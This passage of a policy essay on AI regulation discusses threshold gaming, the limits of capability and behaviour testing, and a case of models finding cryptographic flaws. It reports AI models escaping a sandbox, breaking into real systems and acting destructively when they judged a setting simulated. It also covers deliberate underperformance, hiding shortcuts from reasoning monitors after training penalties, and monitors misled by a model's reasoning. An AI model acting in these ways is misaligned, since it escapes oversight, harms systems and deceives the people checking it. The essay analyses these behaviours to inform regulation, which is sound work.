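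Using several measures helps prevent gaming if exceeding any one of them triggers the rule. The 2022 chip rule covered only chips that exceeded two limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by getting under the easier one. The final draft of SB 1047 had the same weakness, since a developer could have stayed outside it by getting under either the compute figure or the cost figure. The 2023 chip rule closed that route but restricted more chips. Thresholds that move with the industry also make it harder to design a model to stay just under them, though they make planning harder for honest companies too.

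Tax law offers another remedy, the general anti-avoidance rule, which lets a court disregard an arrangement set up mainly to avoid tax. An AI law could similarly cover any developer that organised its training mainly to stay below the threshold. This would be hard to prove, because compute is expensive and every developer has an innocent reason to use less of it. A narrower clause would work better. It could treat related training runs as one, or count all computation that contributed to a model's abilities, whoever performed it, and officials would not have to prove intent.

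All these remedies depend on accurate figures. Mehta proposes that developers publish both their own calculation and one that follows a standard method, and that outside auditors be able to check the inputs and penalise serious errors. Banking rules also set a floor. A bank that uses its own risk model cannot report less than 72.5% of the figure the standard method gives. If a developer calculated 9 × 10^25 operations and the standard method gave 1.5 × 10^26, such a floor would raise the reported figure to about 1.09 × 10^26, just above the state threshold.

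In the French study, payroll records exposed the false headcounts because employers filed them for another purpose and faced heavy fines for mistakes. Cloud companies' bills could similarly help auditors check training compute, since a provider has a financial incentive to charge for each hour of chip use. A developer that owns its data centres receives no such bill, so an auditor would need the machines' activity logs and could compare them with the site's electricity use.

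## Can dangerous capability or behaviour be detected before harm?

A regulator would need evidence of danger before anything went wrong, even if every developer counted its training compute honestly and nobody gamed a test. Testers can look for a dangerous capability by asking a model to do something harmful under controlled conditions, and they can watch how the model behaves in trials or early use. Capability tests tend to miss a danger when testers don't try hard enough to bring it out, while tests of behaviour tend to miss it when there are too few trials or the trials leave out the situations in which the model misbehaves.

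### What a failed attempt shows

When OpenAI's Astra broke out of a well-defended web browser, the result clearly showed that the model could do it. If Astra had failed, the testers would have learned only that it hadn't done it with those tools and instructions in that many hours. Another team might have succeeded the next day by changing any of these.

AI researchers call the work of getting a model's best performance "elicitation". *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) notes that different ways of prompting, steering or further training a model can bring out different fractions of what it can do. Instructions alone can make a large difference. Google DeepMind researchers added plausible but wrong advice to the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, according to EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline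 in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026). Warning the model to watch for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss. These researchers misled the model on purpose, but a tester could do so by accident, for instance by suggesting a method that suited an older system. If a law set its threshold at 50%, the bad advice would make a model capable of exceeding the threshold score below it.

Test results also depend on how much time and money an AI agent is allowed. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) tests agents on past flaws in real software, varying the time limit for each task from 30 to 90 minutes and the spending limit from $1 to $10. Success rates rose substantially between 30 and 60 minutes, and by less after that. Claude Opus 4.5, which cost much more per token than the other models, did worse than they did on a small budget but could get the best results on a sufficient one. More than half of its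 runs hit the spending limit and stopped early. A regulator who allowed every model only a dollar or two per task could have ranked the strongest model in the study among the weaker ones.

Testing a model on a small budget may underestimate its value to attackers more than its value to defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) calculated how completed runs would have scored with less money, so each comparison involved the same model and task. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, success rose with the budget because models could explore for longer and run more commands. On a defensive benchmark, where models investigated attacks as a security analyst would, a larger budget brought no meaningful improvement.

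A larger token budget doesn't always improve a model's results, even in hacking. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model whose success rate on Cybench barely changed when researchers simulated a much larger token limit, even though it had reached the original limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed. If a model's results stop improving as its budget grows, testers have some reason to think they have found the limit of its ability, at least with those tools.

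Whether testing reveals a dangerous capability also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a model finds a working attack in 1% of its tries. A testing team that makes 20 tries has an 82% chance of seeing only failures, while a criminal who makes 200 has an 87% chance of at least one success.

A model might also do worse on a test than it could. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on one of its models, covers deliberate underperformance in a section of its assessment of weapons-related abilities.

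A failed attempt to elicit a dangerous capability is useful evidence only if the testers also report the tools, budget and number of tries they used, and it becomes less useful as better tools appear. In 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a model because it could not rule out that the model had dangerous abilities.

### Ten thousand clean trials

Taking a colleague's password requires little skill, so a test of behaviour has to measure how often a model will do it. Suppose testers give an office agent 10,000 tasks and it never gets round a restriction. If p is the true rate of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^10,000. The highest rate that the record allows, at 95% confidence, is the one at which testers would still see no failures 5% of the time:

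(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean trials, that limit is about 3 in 10,000, and at that rate a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. The same trials are also consistent with no failures at all.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate they allow | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
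|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

At ten cents a trial, three billion trials would cost $300 million, and the developer would have to repeat them whenever it changed the model. Nobody needs that much assurance against mild failures. If each failure wasted $10 of somebody's time, 300,000 failures in a billion uses would cost $3 million, which a large company could refund. But even a million clean trials would be far too few if each failure could shut down a hospital.

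The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers wrote 100 office situations and ran each one 100 times, and the agent always did the same thing in the same situation, they would have only 100 independent trials. The limit would then be about 3%, or 30 million failures in a billion uses.

### Rare situations

The trials also have to resemble real use, because a model may behave differently when it believes it is in a simulation. When Anthropic investigated its models' attacks on real systems, it found that in about 0.025% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos 5, the model reasoned that it was in a simulation and treated reckless, dishonest or destructive acts as acceptable. At that rate, a tester who sampled 10,000 episodes at random would have an 8% chance of seeing no such behaviour.

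These episodes occurred mostly in tasks where the model operated a computer through its screen, some of which a fault had made impossible. If such tasks made up 1% of training, the rate among them would be 2.5%, and a tester would need only about 120 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. A test without such tasks would never show it, however many trials it included.

Anthropic's tests before release had a gap like this. They failed to predict the four incidents in which its models broke into real systems, because they had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved within its bounds. When the company later simulated such exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. Anthropic warns that these rates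 are probably too high, because its automated tester tries to provoke misbehaviour. Still, they suggest that Mythos 5 was quite prone to harmful actions in a situation that the earlier tests had left out.

The rate of misbehaviour also depends on what an official counts. The four incidents involved seven runs. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, a rate of one run in 69 million. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed a model could have reached the internet during a hacking exercise. That search found six of the seven runs, or one in 23,500. A developer could truthfully report either figure as its incident rate, so a law that set a maximum rate would have to specify which uses to count.

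Some models can also tell a test from ordinary use, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models were right when they concluded that its replicas of the incidents were simulations. A model that recognises a test can behave better or worse than it would in ordinary use. In the simulated hacking exercises, the models took severely harmful actions only when they believed that at least part of the situation was fake, so the results may exaggerate the danger. Anthropic says that designing tests that are representative of ordinary use is an open research problem.

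Tests of behaviour can still help compare models. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and tried it on eight of its production models, none of which attacked. Researchers had also deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged cheating, and that version attacked in 38% of runs. The test can't guarantee that the eight production models would never attack, but it can identify a model whose training has gone badly wrong, and a regulator could examine that model first.

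### Training away the evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor it for signs of trouble. This can give early warning, since a model may describe a plan before carrying it out. A regulator might therefore too readily treat reasoning without such signs as evidence that a model is safe.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that shows the danger of doing so. To improve the model's conduct, Google penalised it for taking shortcuts, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly, such as by writing a program that passes its tests but doesn't work. Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and was not part of a production model.

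*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report. Over the course of training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the change.

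Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts early in training, and the number then rose by the same 26%:

| | Mentioned | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 888 | 112 | 1,000 |
| End of training | 801 | 459 | 1,260 |

The model was taking about a quarter more shortcuts, including four times as many that it did not mention. An inspector who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would nevertheless report a 10% improvement, and one who counted suspicious words would report a 61% improvement.

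Volkswagen's engineers deliberately made their cars look clean in a test, but nobody at Google meant to make a model hide its shortcuts. A legal standard that rewarded the appearance of good behaviour could therefore lead even an honest company to produce models that hide their shortcuts. If a law imposed lighter duties on models that rarely wrote about cheating, developers would have a reason to train their models not to write about it, and the regulator would lose one of its best sources of evidence.

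Google cites the result to illustrate why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Lawmakers could forbid developers to train a model against the evidence that a regulator relies on, and require them to disclose when they have done so by accident. Inspectors should also examine the finished work, for instance by testing a model's program on new data, because a shortcut can show up there even if the model never mentioned it.

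Reasoning can mislead a monitor even without such a penalty. Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors over the record of Mythos 5's attack, in which the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the record included this reasoning, and about 50% when it included only the actions and their results. In another of the incidents, removing the reasoning would have made detection harder, because the monitor caught the model only after the model had noticed and written down the harm it caused. A developer would do better to check the record both with and without the reasoning.

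Written reasoning may also become less informative over time. OpenAI's research in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) indicates that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way.

### Flaws in the internet's cryptography

A capability test can also uncover a danger before any model misbehaves. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their tests of unreleased models had turned up flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Each company made its discovery independently. The flaws lie in the mathematics behind those methods, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies named no algorithm and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had already told the US government, which issued a warning on 2 December.

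The companies have withheld their methods, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies are switching their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers and rests on different mathematics. They had planned to finish several years from now but have moved the date to the first half of 2027.

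A trigger based on misconduct would have missed this danger. The discoveries came from tests of what the models could do, and the statement describes no misbehaviour or harm, so none of the four kinds of incident in California's SB 53 applies. Waiting for the first misuse would also have been particularly risky, because someone who breaks a code can read other people's messages undetected.

An earlier sign of this ability came in July, when Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had helped its researchers find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use, so officials watching only for harm would have had no reason to act. Tracking capability would have given them several months' notice that models were getting better at this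 kind of work.

In September, OpenAI had also restricted a model because of its capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company initially limited Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers after the model reached the Critical threshold.

The cryptography case is good evidence for testing capability, but weaker evidence for setting a threshold in advance. The joint statement doesn't mention a threshold, and the companies appear to have judged the findings serious without using one. They have also withheld the exact discovery dates, so outsiders can't tell how long the government or the public waited to hear.

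Even with a clear finding of capability, officials still had to judge how urgent the danger was. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but said in a joint statement with two other federal bodies the same day that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. They may be compatible, since a military secret has to stay safe for much longer than a card payment.

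A company's tests also can't show what its competitors have found. The joint statement notes that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research too. It also says that the findings do not affect the federal post-quantum standards. That is reassuring about these weaknesses, but it doesn't rule out a later model finding others.

### Which harms give enough warning?

A warning is early enough only if people have time to act on it. A developer may be able to add a filter in days, but replacing the cryptography in a large organisation can take years. Suppose a company discovers a flaw that takes 18 months to fix, and a hostile group finds the same flaw 12 months later. Even if the company starts the repair immediately, its systems will be exposed for six months. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to be widely available in less than a year, so testers need to notice a capability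 while it is still developing if the repairs it requires are slow.

Evidence from behaviour works best when failures are frequent and people can undo the damage. If a company's agents perform 10 million tasks a month and get round a restriction in 3 of every 10,000, that makes 3,000 failures a month. Even if the company notices only 1% of them, it gets about one warning a day. Long delays in detecting incidents, like those of 2026, are tolerable when the damage is as small as a false tip in a spam folder. A capability test would probably not help much with such cases.

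Observed behaviour is a poor guide to rare and severe harm. A failure that occurs once in 10 billion tasks would happen about once in 83 years at 10 million tasks a month, and tests would almost certainly miss it. If use grew to 10 billion tasks a month, it would happen about once a month. If each such failure could kill thousands of people, there might be no clear warning before the first disaster.

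Capability tests are more useful than observing behaviour when a rare and severe harm depends on an unusual ability, such as breaking a cipher or designing a pathogen. A tester can ask the model to attempt a safe version of the hardest step, without waiting for a criminal to try the real one. If the model succeeds, its developer can restrict access before anyone misuses it. If the model fails, how reassuring that is depends on how much effort went into the test.

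Some rare and severe harms require no unusual ability. An agent with access to a power company's controls might cause a blackout with one command that any technician could type. A capability test would flag every competent agent, and 10,000 clean trials would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. The power company could reduce the risk further by requiring a person to approve each command. If that person caught 99 of every 100 dangerous commands, the upper limit would fall to 3 in a million, the same as after a million clean trials.
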